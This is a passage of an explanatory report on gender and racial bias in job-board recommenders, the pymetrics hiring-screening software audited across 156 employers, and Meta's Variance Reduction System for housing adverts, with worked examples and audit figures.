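But the share of top-ten adverts that differed between the male and female lists rose from 9.7% at the first login to 17.6% at the end. Across all recommendations, the gap in stereotypically female content therefore grew from just over 0.04 standard deviations to more than 0.10. By this measure, more than half of the final gap arose after the boards could start learning from behaviour. The gaps in pay and experience showed no significant trend.

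It is less clear whose behaviour made the lists differ. They diverged most during the first two weeks, when only recruiters could act, and pairs whose profiles attracted more views from recruiters later received more dissimilar lists. Some of this may be because busy labour markets have both more recruiters and more vacancies to choose from. The profiles' own applications may also have widened the gap, but when Zhang and Kuhn compared lists a few seconds apart, just before and just after an application, the gap in content had not grown significantly.

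All the profiles applied to whichever jobs the board ranked highest, just as the simulated residents ate only at recommended restaurants. With real users, the board might show fewer stereotyped adverts to a woman who ignored them and more to one who liked them. The boards may also have changed their systems since 2021.

Zhang and Kuhn take no position on how large the gap should be. The profiles in their study stated no preferences about hours or travel, so the boards were in effect using gender to guess them. This saves time for women who want regular hours, but makes suitable jobs harder to find for women who don't. Zhang and Kuhn suggest that boards ask jobseekers for more detail about their preferences.

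### A French recommender without gender

Removing gender and names would eliminate the systematic gaps in this experiment, because nothing else distinguishes the two profiles. Among real jobseekers, work histories and search criteria can still indicate gender. In *Fairness in job recommendations*, Bied, Gaillac and colleagues (2023) examined a recommender developed with the French public employment service, which was trained on past hires and did not receive jobseekers' gender. The evaluation was offline, because the service was not using the recommender to send recommendations.

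The team looked at the top recommendation for each of 358,682 people registered as jobseekers during one week of 2022. It first compared women with men directly, then adjusted for their search criteria and qualifications. The adjusted comparison excluded people whose characteristics nearly determined their gender, which left 234,145. The team used the criteria and qualifications to predict both the person's gender and the recommended job's features, then tested whether the errors in the two predictions were related.

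| Women's top recommendation compared with men's | Before adjustment, everyone | After adjustment, comparable people |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 2.3% lower | 0.4% lower |
| Weekly hours | 2.9 fewer | 0.4 fewer |
| In an occupation where women are under 20% of jobseekers | 41 percentage points less often | 3 points less often |
| Fit with the person's own search criteria, from 0 to 1 | 0.028 lower | 0.011 lower |

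Some of the drop in the pay gap comes from excluding people who had no close counterpart of the other gender. Among the comparable people, the gap was 1.6% before adjustment, so search criteria and qualifications explain about three quarters of it. That part of the gap may still be unfair. A woman may ask for a lower wage because employers have underpaid her before, and the adjustment then treats the resulting recommendation as her preference.

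Women's recommendations matched their stated criteria less well than men's, but the recommender was slightly better at predicting where women would be hired. The job a person eventually got was among the top 20 recommendations for 36.6% of women and 33.3% of men. Someone who compared only this measure of utility between women and men would have concluded that the system served women better.

Bied and colleagues also compared the recommendations with the jobs people actually got. Among people who found work, the adjusted gender pay gap was 1.0% in the jobs they got and 0.5% in the jobs recommended to them, a difference that could be due to chance. Women were 14 percentage points less likely than comparable men to be hired in a male-dominated occupation, but only 6 points less likely to have one as their top recommendation. The recommender thus reproduced or reduced existing gaps. Not widening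 those gaps is a modest standard, because a system can meet it while copying discrimination by recruiters.

The team then tried to make the recommender ignore gender by training it against a second model that predicts gender. At the strongest setting, the second model's predictions were right only 53% of the time. Among comparable people who found work, the unadjusted pay gap in recommendations fell from 1.2% to 0.1%, and the gap in weekly hours fell from 1.9 to 0.3. The share of people's eventual jobs that appeared in their top 20 recommendations fell from 35.1% to 33.5%, with a slightly larger drop for women than for men. Some of this drop may not be real because the test, like other offline tests, treats recommending a suitable job as a mistake if the person never saw that job.

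### From the list to pay

A biased list can affect earnings only if it leads jobseekers to click on different vacancies, apply for different jobs, be hired for one of them and earn a different wage. Zhang and Kuhn measured the list but none of these later steps. Hiring also depends on how employers and their software screen applicants.

A large Swedish experiment followed all the steps, but it compared people who received recommendations with people who did not, rather than biased lists with unbiased ones. For *How can AI improve search and matching?* (2023), Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot built a collaborative filtering system for Platsbanken, the country's largest job board. From April 2021 to March 2022, they showed recommendations to a random half of 1.9 million users and let the system recommend a random half of about 605,000 vacancies. They could follow employment and earnings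 in official records for users who had registered as unemployed.

| Step | Chinese audit | Swedish experiment |
|---|---|---|
| List | 12.4% of adverts differed by gender | Half of the users saw recommendations |
| Click | Not measured | 44% more clicks on recommended vacancies |
| Application | Fixed in advance: every profile applied to its top ten | 31% more applications to recommended vacancies, no significant change in the total |
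| Hire | Not measured | Employment rose by 0.4 percentage points from 60.5%, or 0.7% |
| Pay | Advertised pay only, 0.2% lower for women | No significant effect on wages |

Without seeing a recommendation, a jobseeker had about a 0.04% chance of ending up at the recommended workplace. Seeing it raised that chance by about 10%, so it took roughly 25,000 recommendations to produce one additional match. A newer abstract on Hensvik's website gives the increase as 5%, which would mean about 50,000 recommendations per additional match if the starting chance is unchanged.

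The Chinese audit collected about 80 recommendations per profile, of which about ten were unique to one gender. At the Swedish rates, very roughly between one in 5,000 and one in 2,500 jobseekers would end up working somewhere different because of those ten. The true number could be much higher, since the Swedish site placed its recommendations at the bottom of the page. People who use the Chinese boards may rely on recommendations more, and may use the boards for much longer than the audit lasted.

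### Why 0.2% is not a loss of earnings

The 0.2% gap is an average over adverts, but a person usually takes only one job. Suppose a man and a woman are each shown ten jobs. Nine are the same and pay 100,000 yuan a year, while the tenth pays 120,000 on his list and 100,000 on hers, so the average gap is 2%. Not seeing the better-paid job costs her 20,000 yuan a year if she would have got it, but nothing if she would not have applied or finds it through a keyword search.

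Advertised pay is also an imperfect guide to wages. Many adverts give a range, for which Zhang and Kuhn used the midpoint, and the employer may offer a different amount. A lower wage may come with shorter hours, which some people would prefer. Because both profiles in a pair asked for the same narrow type of work, the 0.2% excludes any pay women lose when stereotypes lead them to search in lower-paid occupations.

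The Swedish results on wages cannot replace this figure. Le Barbanchon and colleagues could rule out only wage effects larger than 5% in either direction, 25 times the gap in advertised pay. Recommendations had similar effects on women's and men's clicks, applications, employment and earnings. This suggests that women gained about as much as men from having recommendations, but they might still have gained from seeing the ones men received.

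In a French trial described in *The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search*, Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues (2024) emailed about 500,000 jobseekers with links to firms that were likely to hire. Only about 7% of the recommendations led to an application, and the emails accounted for just one percentage point of that. About one in 143 of the additional applications led to a job. Le Barbanchon and colleagues note that the effects in this trial differed strongly between women and men, unlike those in their own study.

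### Jobs people want and jobs they can get

If a job board recommends different jobs to women and men, someone still has to decide which list is better for whom. Advertised pay is one criterion, but a well-paid job is of little use to an applicant who has no chance of getting it. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (Bied, Caillou and colleagues, 2026) proposes ranking vacancies by expected gain, which is roughly the chance that an application succeeds multiplied by how much better off the person would be in the job.

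Suppose the bookkeeper has a 20% chance of getting the payroll post, which is worth 100 to her, and a 10% chance of getting the finance manager's post, which is worth 300. Her expected gains are 20 and 30, so the manager's post should come first. A recommender that considers only the chance of being hired would put the payroll post first. In the team's two field experiments with the French employment service, algorithms closer to the expected-gain rule attracted more clicks and applications than the earlier ones. The best of them came close to the ideal ranking by the team's own estimate of jobseekers' welfare.

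This rule can still reproduce discrimination by recruiters. If their bias against women cuts the bookkeeper's chance of getting the manager's post to 5%, the expected gain from that post falls to 15 and the payroll post ranks above it. The recommender would then steer her away from the better job, even though it serves her interests as well as it can given how recruiters behave.

French researchers plan to test some of the missing steps. *Using Data to Improve Job Search*, a page by the research project Vadore, outlines randomised experiments on fairness adjustments to the French recommender. J-PAL's *Recommender System in the Labor-Market* describes a planned trial that will give recommendations from software to the advisers who shortlist candidates for employers. The researchers will randomly vary the use of the software across local labour markets and firms, and check whether it ranks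 women too low.

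## Hiring algorithms at 156 employers

Screening software often scores job applications before a recruiter reads them. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses the results of 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people sent to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. All the employers used the same vendor, pymetrics.

Hiring software of this kind is a borderline recommender system. It scores applicants for an employer and labels each one "recommend" or "do not recommend", but it doesn't learn a user's tastes or pick from a catalogue. The applicants are the items, so the question is one of item-side fairness. This is also the best-documented case of a use that the EU AI Act lists as high-risk, because the researchers had the labels the software gave to real applicants.

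### From games to a verdict

Applicants to these employers play 12 or 16 short online games, which are meant to measure traits such as planning, altruism and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model on the results:

1. At least 50 current employees in the role play the games and serve as examples of suitable people.
2. Random profiles from the pymetrics database serve as the contrast.
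3. The model gives each applicant a score from 0 to 1 for how closely their play resembles that of the employees.
4. A score above 0.5 becomes a recommendation.

The average position had 2,404 applications, and the software recommended 58.2% of them. Employers make the final choice, and some see applicants sorted into three or five grades instead of two. But no recruiter can read thousands of applications per vacancy, so Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as a rejection.

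The researchers had the game results, score, verdict, job and employer for every application, and an ID number let them follow each applicant across employers. About 40% of applicants had stated their race.

### The four-fifths rule

US employment law prohibits intentional discrimination. It also prohibits unintentional discrimination that is unjustified or avoidable, as Brookings' *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring* explains. A hiring procedure has an adverse impact if it puts a protected group at a disproportionate disadvantage, whatever the employer intended. The usual test is the four-fifths rule, which compares how often two groups pass:

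impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most successful group.

A ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Bommasani and colleagues also required the difference to be statistically significant. They calculated

*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)],

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants and *p* is the selection rate of both groups together. A *z* of at least 1.96, in either direction, counts as significant. Because hundreds of tests produce some false alarms, they then applied a stricter threshold, designed to keep false alarms to about 5% of the positions flagged.

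| | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended, all positions pooled | 52.5% | 53.3% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact against the group | 82 | 47 | 6 | 4 |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.87% | 14.74% | 1.56% | 0.82% |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the most successful one there | 11,513 | 29,320 | 647 | 1,519 |

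The figure of 25.87% is a share of applications, but some accounts misreport it. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), for example, describes it as a share of Black applicants. The share of Black applicants who applied to at least one such position was higher, at 30.7%. Neither figure is the share of people who lost a recommendation. The 11,513 missing recommendations amount to about 7.5% of all applications from Black applicants.

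Black applicants submitted almost 40,000 applications to the 82 positions where the test found adverse impact, so the missing recommendations imply an average gap of 29 percentage points from the most successful group. These positions averaged about 490 applications from Black applicants, compared with roughly 200 for all the positions tested. The flagged positions were larger partly because a gap reaches statistical significance more easily when there are more applicants, so the test probably missed some smaller positions with gaps just as wide.

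### How pooling hides the gap

None of this is visible in the first row of the table. The pooled rate for Black applicants is 90% of the rate for white applicants, comfortably above four fifths. A made-up example with two positions shows how that can happen:

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.5, against Black applicants |
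| Position 2 | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.5, against white applicants |
| Pooled | 90 of 200 (45%) | 90 of 200 (45%) | 1 |

Each position fails the test by a wide margin, with a *z* of 4.3, but the pooled data look perfectly fair. In Stanford HAI's example, the two positions are a warehouse job and a finance job. A Black applicant for the finance job gains nothing when the software favors Black applicants for the warehouse job.

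In Smith's (2026) interview, *Q&A*, Bana, one of the researchers, says they found roughly this pattern. The published counts suggest a slightly different one, since the test flagged 82 positions against Black applicants and only four against white applicants. The average probably hid wide gaps at some positions mainly because positions with small gaps or none dominated it, rather than because opposite gaps cancelled out. Suppose the software recommends white applicants 58.3% of the time at every position. If the rate for Black applicants is 29 points lower in 26% of their applications and the same in the rest, their pooled rate is about 51% and the impact ratio is 0.87, which still passes.

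Researchers from pymetrics had earlier studied the company's results and found no differences large enough to prompt scrutiny under US rules. They reported averages over many positions, and according to Bana they covered far fewer positions than the new study, some of them overseas. Bommasani and colleagues also find no such differences when they pool their own data. The disagreement is therefore about whether to pool positions or analyze each one separately. The newer study has the better case because US guidelines assess each job separately. DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, also says the law already requires position-by-position analysis.

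The vendor, pymetrics, aims to prevent adverse impact by removing bias from every model it builds. In a study it funded, outside researchers confirmed that seven models had been trained under a constraint meant to do this. But a model can satisfy such a constraint on its training data and still produce a gap between groups when different people apply.

### An audit that the software passed

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. The city's worked example appears to merge the data of all of a vendor's clients, the practice that Bommasani and colleagues criticise. pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment* summarises an audit of this kind from July 2025, which used pooled data from 2024. By then the company belonged to Harver, another vendor of hiring software. The software passed the audit, with Black applicants having the highest selection rate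 of the four main racial groups, at 59.0%, compared with 57.1% for white and 53.9% for Asian applicants.

Black applicants had the lowest rate of the four groups in the earlier data. The change since then may have come from better models or from Black applicants applying for different jobs, and pooled figures cannot separate the two explanations. The auditor's report states that it does not certify the software as free of bias, but the summary for employers says the results show the assessments are fair.

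Harver did not respond to a request for comment on the new study, according to *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The data agreement gave pymetrics the right to start fixing any problems before publication and to have those efforts described in the paper, but the paper describes none.

### Rejected everywhere

A jobseeker rejected by one employer is less likely to be judged differently by the next if both use the same software. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) models this situation by letting each firm either rank candidates itself or buy a ranking from a single vendor. The vendor's ranking is more accurate, but every firm that buys it gets the same ranking, including the same mistakes.

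Pymetrics assessments overlap across employers because the company stores an applicant's game results and reuses them for any other application within 330 days. Forty-two of its models served more than one employer, and an applicant to two employers that shared a model would have received the same score at both. Few people applied to two such employers. More often, different models gave similar weight to the same stored results.

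Bommasani and colleagues define systemic rejection as the software turning a person down for every position she applies to. Some of this would happen by chance, so they compare it with a baseline that assumes each decision is independent. If the rejection rates for three positions are 40%, 50% and 60%, the baseline for someone who applies to all three is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 12%.

Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected from all four, and 4% of those who applied to ten were rejected from all ten. Both rates exceeded the baseline, as did the rate for every other number of applications. As a rough comparison, if each position independently rejected the average 41.8% of applicants, about 3% of people would be rejected from all four positions and 0.02% from all ten.

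The figure for ten applications has received more attention, but only 522 applicants applied to exactly ten positions, so 4% is about 21 people. The figure for four applications is much firmer evidence because it covers 35,712 people, about 3,600 of whom got no recommendation. Both groups are unusual, since 84% of applicants applied to only one position that used pymetrics. The data also don't include applications to employers with other vendors, so "everywhere" refers only to positions that used pymetrics.

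### Is the shared software to blame?

A shared vendor may not have caused the excess over the baseline. Some people are poor candidates for most of the jobs they apply for, and recruiters judging them separately would often reject them too. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of applicant quality, and that this affects their finding on systemic rejection.

Their main evidence against this explanation comes from an experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Most of these companies probably did not share a vendor. Bommasani and colleagues grouped the applications into "applicants" with the same first name, race, gender and other traits, and found that every employer rejected an applicant about as often as would be expected if employers decided independently. Among applicants with four applications,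 for example, 28.9% received no reply from any employer, compared with an expected 33.3%.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed the applications to be equally appealing apart from the traits they were testing, which left hardly any strong or weak candidates for employers to agree about. Real applicants differ far more. The experiment shows that the baseline works for nearly interchangeable applicants, but it doesn't show that separate employers would judge real applicants independently. A better comparison would follow real people who applied to several employers that use different vendors.

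To test whether applying more widely would help, the researchers also had pymetrics score a random sample of 1,000 applicants with 495 models. Scoring succeeded for 939 applicants, all of whom received at least 52 recommendations. The researchers then limited each person to plausible models, meaning those that shared at least one applicant with a model that had already scored the person. Under this limit, people had to apply to 25 positions to bring their chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%. Ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent.

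This makes it unlikely that many people are shut out completely, but 25 applications is a lot to ask of someone when the average applicant sent 1.24. And a recommendation only gets the application in front of a recruiter.

### From a recommendation to a job

Bommasani and colleagues have data on the software's recommendations, but not on whom the employers interviewed or hired, or what those people earned. The 40,833 missing recommendations for Black and Asian applicants therefore can't be counted as lost jobs.

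The data also can't show whether human screeners would have done better. The study has no comparison group of similar applicants screened by people, and Bana says it contains no causal evidence, although Stanford HAI writes that the tools "increase racial bias". Bommasani and colleagues mention that Kline's team found discrimination against distinctively Black names at 7% of positions, while 10.6% of the positions tested in this study had adverse impact against Black applicants. The two figures measure different things because Kline's team compared nearly equivalent applications, whereas real applicants may differ in ways that matter for the job.

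Adverse impact is not proof of illegal discrimination. Guidance from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) treats whether a tool validly measures job-related traits as a separate stage of the legal analysis. An employer can defend a procedure that is necessary for the job, unless an equally useful one would do less harm. The researchers could not test either point. The law may also change, since a 2025 presidential order called the doctrine of disparate impact into question. Only about a third of the applicants whose country is known lived in the United States, so for many of these positions the four-fifths rule is a benchmark rather than the applicable law.

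It is also unclear who would be liable. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports that a federal judge has allowed Workday, another vendor, to be treated as an employer under anti-discrimination law. The plaintiff, a Black jobseeker, says he was passed over for more than 100 positions at companies that used Workday's software. Bana still expects most of the legal risk to fall on the companies that do the hiring.

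Nobody knows what caused the gaps. The games don't ask about race, but Bana suspects that some behaviour in them acts as a proxy for it. One game uses balloons to measure risk tolerance, which may be different in people who have been poor. Training the algorithms on current employees could also contribute to the gaps if a firm's workforce is mostly white. HR Brew's *AI hiring tools may be more biased than we thought* points out that games are a popular but not a dominant way of screening applicants, so the results may not hold for software that reads CVs.

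Employers could supply much of the missing evidence. Bana advises them to let a random selection of applicants through the first stage regardless of their scores, and see how they do. If applicants the software would have rejected do as well in the job as the others, the software is turning away good candidates, and the employer can check whether this happens more often to one group. The method takes some interview time, but it would also show whether the scores predict job performance at all.

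### Why such data are rare

Outsiders can test a job board by creating accounts, as Zhang and Kuhn did in China, but screening software runs inside companies, and researchers usually can't test it without buying it. Studies of a single employer can't show whether people rejected there are also rejected elsewhere. Experiments with invented applicants measure the employer's response but not how software affected it. Only the vendor has the results for the same person at many employers, and Bana says that most vendors keep them private.

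pymetrics was an exception. It shared its data voluntarily and had 30 days to review the paper, but could demand only the removal of confidential information. Even so, other researchers will find the results hard to check. The agreement did not let the team pass the data on without permission, and it required them to delete their copy within a day of the end of the term, which was 31 December 2025.

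The study may make similar research harder, because a vendor that sees what happened to pymetrics has good reason to refuse such requests. Bommasani and colleagues warn that employers may also stop asking applicants about race, and nobody can calculate an impact ratio without that information. In Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* (2026), Bommasani calls further research of this kind "incredibly unlikely" without new policy. The team recommends that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for very large online platforms.

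## Who is shown job and housing adverts on Facebook

People can only apply for jobs they know about, and many learn of jobs and homes from adverts on social media, where a recommender system chooses who sees each one. Software that screens job applicants is hard to study without the vendor's consent, but anyone can test Facebook's system by buying adverts and recording who they reach, as researchers have done since 2019. From 2023, a court settlement required Facebook's owner, Meta, to limit how unevenly it showed housing adverts in the United States.

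### How an auction skews an advert aimed at everyone

When a space for an advert comes up in a user's feed, Facebook holds an automatic auction among the adverts aimed at that user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula for an advert's value in the auction:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score.

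The action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking on the advert. Advertisers usually set only a budget, and Meta's software bids for them.

Suppose a haulage firm advertises for drivers and targets all adults. It bids $2 per click, and the advert's quality score is worth $0.01. If the software predicts that 2% of men and 1% of women will click, the advert is worth $0.05 in an auction to show it to a man and $0.03 in an auction to show it to a woman. If the best competing advert is worth $0.04 in both, the firm wins every auction for men and loses every auction for women. In practice, the value of the best competing advert varies between auctions, so the skew is usually partial.

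Adverts can also reach an uneven audience even when the predictions for men and women are equal. If shops pay heavily to reach women, the competing advert may be worth $0.06 in auctions for women and $0.04 in those for men. The haulage firm then reaches mostly men because they cost less to reach.

### Two audits of job adverts

In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues showed that both effects occur on Facebook. They bought adverts with identical targeting and compared the audiences. Adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. The audience for supermarket cashier jobs was 85% female, and the audience for taxi jobs was 75% Black. The audience also varied with budget, with men making up more than 55% for the cheapest campaigns and less than 45% for the most expensive.

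These results don't show whether the software was discriminating or only finding qualified people, since lumber and cashier jobs need different skills. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, therefore compared jobs that need similar qualifications but employ different shares of women. One pair of adverts was for delivery drivers at Domino's, a pizza chain whose drivers are almost all men, and at Instacart, a grocery service where more than half are women. Both adverts ran at the same time and targeted the same people. If only qualifications mattered, women should have made up about the same share of each audience.

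The team found a gender skew on Facebook that qualifications could not explain, and no such skew on LinkedIn. Women may still be less interested in working for Domino's, so the click predictions could be accurate. But the exceptions in US employment law for genuine job requirements do not cover predictions of who will click.

### The 2022 settlement

In August 2018 an official at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development filed a complaint against Facebook over its housing adverts. The Justice Department sued the company, by then renamed Meta, in June 2022, in its first case against algorithmic discrimination under the Fair Housing Act. The two sides settled at once, and Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, which was the legal maximum at the time, according to the Justice Department's case page.

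In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denies wrongdoing but agrees to withdraw a tool that let housing advertisers target people resembling their existing customers, and to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System. The agreement covers adverts for homes and related services such as mortgages and home insurance. The complaint alleged discrimination by seven characteristics, including disability, religion and family status, but the new system measures only sex and estimated ethnicity.

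### How the Variance Reduction System works

The settlement defines what the system has to measure. Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, a paper by Meta staff, describe how it changes delivery. One of them, Miranda Bogen, had also worked on the 2019 audit. The system goes through these steps:

1. It finds the eligible audience: everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one advert of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days.
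2. It works out each group's share of all the adverts that this audience saw in those 30 days. This is the target share.
3. Once the advert is running, it counts each group's share of the impressions, meaning the times the advert appeared on someone's screen. The people who saw it are the actual audience.
4. It calculates the gap, which Meta calls "variance" although it is unrelated to the statistical term:

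   gap = ½ × Σ |target share − actual share|.

5. Before each auction, it can multiply the advertiser's bid by a fixed number to raise or lower the advert's chance of winning.
6. It updates the gap after each batch of impressions and repeats the process.

For example, an eligible audience might consist of 100 women who each saw 30 adverts in the past month and 100 men who each saw 20. The target share for women is then 60%, even though they are half the audience. If women receive 50% of the impressions of a new housing advert, the gap is ½ × (0.10 + 0.10), or 10%. Shifting a tenth of the advert's impressions from men to women would close it.

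The software in step 5 does not receive anyone's sex or ethnicity. It receives a row of numbers summarising the user's past activity, and an indication of whether each group has had too many or too few impressions. During training it also receives a score for each batch of impressions. If women have had too few impressions and a batch of ten contains seven to women and three to men, the score is 7 − 3 = 4. After many batches, the software can estimate how much a user with a given summary is likely to add to the score. In effect, it estimates a person's group from their behaviour, though Meta does not record the estimate as that person's sex or ethnicity.

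The system uses one model for sex and another for ethnicity to decide whether to raise the bid, and it does not raise the bid when the two disagree. When an advert has reached too few women but too many Black users, the system is therefore unlikely to raise the bid for a Black woman.

Meta set the increase large enough to put a housing advert at the top of the auction about 40% of the time. The reduction puts it at the bottom about 85% of the time. In a two-week live experiment, Timmaraju and colleagues measured how much the system reduced the share of housing adverts with a gap above 10%:

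| | Sex | Estimated ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| Raising bids only | 53.8% | 30.5% |
| Raising and lowering bids | 76.4% | 54.0% |

Lowering bids made a large difference to the score, but it narrows the gap by showing the advert less often to the group that had been seeing it more, which doesn't help anyone in the other group.

### Estimating ethnicity without recording it

Users can state their sex in their profiles, but Meta holds no data on their ethnicity. It estimates this with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines census statistics on surnames and postal areas:

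P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group).

In an invented example with two groups, 60% of people with a certain surname are Black and 40% are white, and a postal area contains 1 in 10,000 of the country's Black residents and 4 in 10,000 of its white residents. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives a Black-to-white ratio of 0.6 to 1.6, so someone with that surname in that area has a 27% chance of being Black. Meta assigns a person to a group only if the probability is at least 50%, so it would count this person as white.

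The system collects the surnames and areas of people who saw an advert until it has a full batch. It then estimates how many belong to each group and adds random noise to the totals so that nobody can identify an individual from them. After that, it clears the batch and keeps only the running totals.

This protects privacy but makes the measurement less certain, especially for small adverts. The method will also misclassify many people, such as Black residents of mostly white suburbs whose surnames are common among white people. Guidehouse, the consultancy that reviewed Meta's compliance, tested the method on artificial data in *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) and found that the results were sensitive to the 50% threshold. It accepted the threshold as standard practice.

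### Targets and reported results

The settlement left the permitted gap open. In January 2023 the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) told the court that the parties had agreed on two limits, 10% and 5%, and on the share of housing adverts that had to stay within each. The targets rose in three stages during 2023. These are the first and last targets for adverts with more than 1,000 impressions, with the results that Guidehouse confirmed:

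| | Target for April 2023 | Result, first period | Target from December 2023 | Result, May to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, gap up to 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, gap up to 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Ethnicity, gap up to 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Ethnicity, gap up to 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

The parties set slightly lower targets for all adverts with at least 300 impressions, and Meta met those too. Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) presents the first verification as a step towards fairer advertising and announces plans to extend the system to job and credit adverts in the United States.

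Guidehouse's calculations matched Meta's to the decimal place on every target, as expected, because it applied the same formula to totals Meta supplied. It also examined Meta's sampling and noise with artificial data and found no problem large enough to change the verdict. But it ran no test adverts, so it had limited means of checking whether the totals were right. Under the settlement, Meta proposed Guidehouse as reviewer and paid its fees, with the Justice Department's consent.

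The table does not show how many adverts would have stayed within the limits without the system, but the live experiment allows a rough estimate. In mid-2024, 6.3% of adverts with at least 300 impressions exceeded the 10% limit for sex and 16.2% exceeded it for ethnicity. If the system was still cutting these shares by 76.4% and 54.0%, as in the experiment, about 27% and 35% of adverts would have exceeded the limits without it. On this estimate, the system raised the share of housing adverts that met the 10% limit for ethnicity from about 65% to 84%.

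### What an advertiser or platform could do within the limits

Imana and colleagues identify three weaknesses in the agreed metric, and Upturn's *VRS Explainer* (2025) repeats them for a general audience.

The metric counts impressions rather than people. If a housing advert is shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, men and women each receive half the impressions. With a target of one half, the gap is zero, even though the advert reached 100 men and only one woman.

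Every advert above the minimum size also counts equally towards the targets, however many impressions it had. Meta could in theory meet them by correcting small adverts and leaving large ones alone. Imana and colleagues estimated the possible effect from about 33,000 US political adverts, for which Meta publishes data. The largest 19% accounted for 79% of all impressions. If housing adverts are similar, Meta could meet a target of 81% of adverts and leave most impressions uncorrected. Nobody has shown that Meta did this, but the reviewer could check by comparing the sizes of adverts that passed and failed.

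The third weakness is that the agreement does not stop Meta from closing a gap by showing an advert to fewer people overall, which is known as levelling down.

Timmaraju and colleagues defend the eligible audience as a reasonable baseline because Meta already restricts how housing advertisers can target people, and because the ranking software does not influence it. But advertisers can upload lists of people to target, as Imana and colleagues did in their own tests. If a landlord uploaded a list of past tenants who were nearly all white, the system's target would be a nearly all-white audience, and the advert could have no gap. Housing advertisers must certify that they obey anti-discrimination law, but the Variance Reduction System would not detect this kind of exclusion.

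### An outside test of the system

Imana and colleagues tested the system in practice by running the same advert twice, once declared as a housing advert, which switches the system on, and once undeclared. Meta may reject undeclared housing adverts, so they used six adverts for other things: a hair product associated with Black women, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. They ran 36 pairs, each advert for a day on a $20 budget. The audiences came from North Carolina's public voter records and contained equal numbers of Black and white women and men.

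In all 18 pairs of adverts that tested race, the gap between Black and white users was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. The system brought the gap below 5% in 15 of those pairs. The gap between men and women needed less correction, since it was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 adverts run without the system.

Outsiders cannot see the target shares, so the team estimated them by averaging the results of the adverts with the system switched on. Adverts with similar results will be close to their average even if that average differs from the real target. The test is therefore good evidence that the system made adverts for golf and hair products reach similar mixes of people, but much weaker evidence that this mix was the one the settlement requires.

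The system reduced the skew far less for job adverts than for housing adverts. When the team declared the hair advert as a housing advert, 43% to 44% of its impressions went to Black users. The share was 55% to 60% when they declared it as a job or credit advert, and 60% to 65% when they left it undeclared. The job and credit versions were therefore 13 to 18 percentage points above the estimated target of 42%. The team tested only one advert on three audiences, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The settlement's targets don't apply to job adverts, and Meta had not published any of its own.

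Adverts with the system also reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching a thousand people cost 12.0% more. These are largely the same finding, because a fixed budget that reaches a tenth fewer people spends about a ninth more on each. In four of six tests with the hair advert, both groups being compared saw less of it. The two versions of each advert ran on separate audiences to avoid bidding against each other, so differences in competition from other advertisers may explain some of the change. Small one-day campaigns may also do worse than longer ones, because the system took a few hours to have an effect.

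A loss of reach can cancel the benefit for the group that the system is meant to help. Suppose an advert reaches 1,000 people, 450 of them women, and the system raises women's share to 50% but cuts the total by 9.8%. The advert would then reach 451 women, one more than before, and 99 fewer men. Women gain more when the original gap is wider. If they made up 30% of the original audience, the same changes would raise the number of women reached from 300 to 451.

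Imana and colleagues also tried splitting the $20 equally between four separate campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In the great majority of tests, this reached more people in every group than the Variance Reduction System did, so the higher cost comes from Meta's design rather than from fairness itself. But splitting the budget would be harder to adopt than the experiment suggests. Housing advertisers cannot select people by sex or race, so Meta would have to do the splitting. To do that, it would need to sort individual users by estimated ethnicity, which the present system avoids.

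Most of this outside evidence comes from a small group of researchers. Aleksandra Korolova worked on both early audits and on the 2025 test. The team has published its data and used only tools open to ordinary advertisers, so others can repeat the experiments.

### After June 2026

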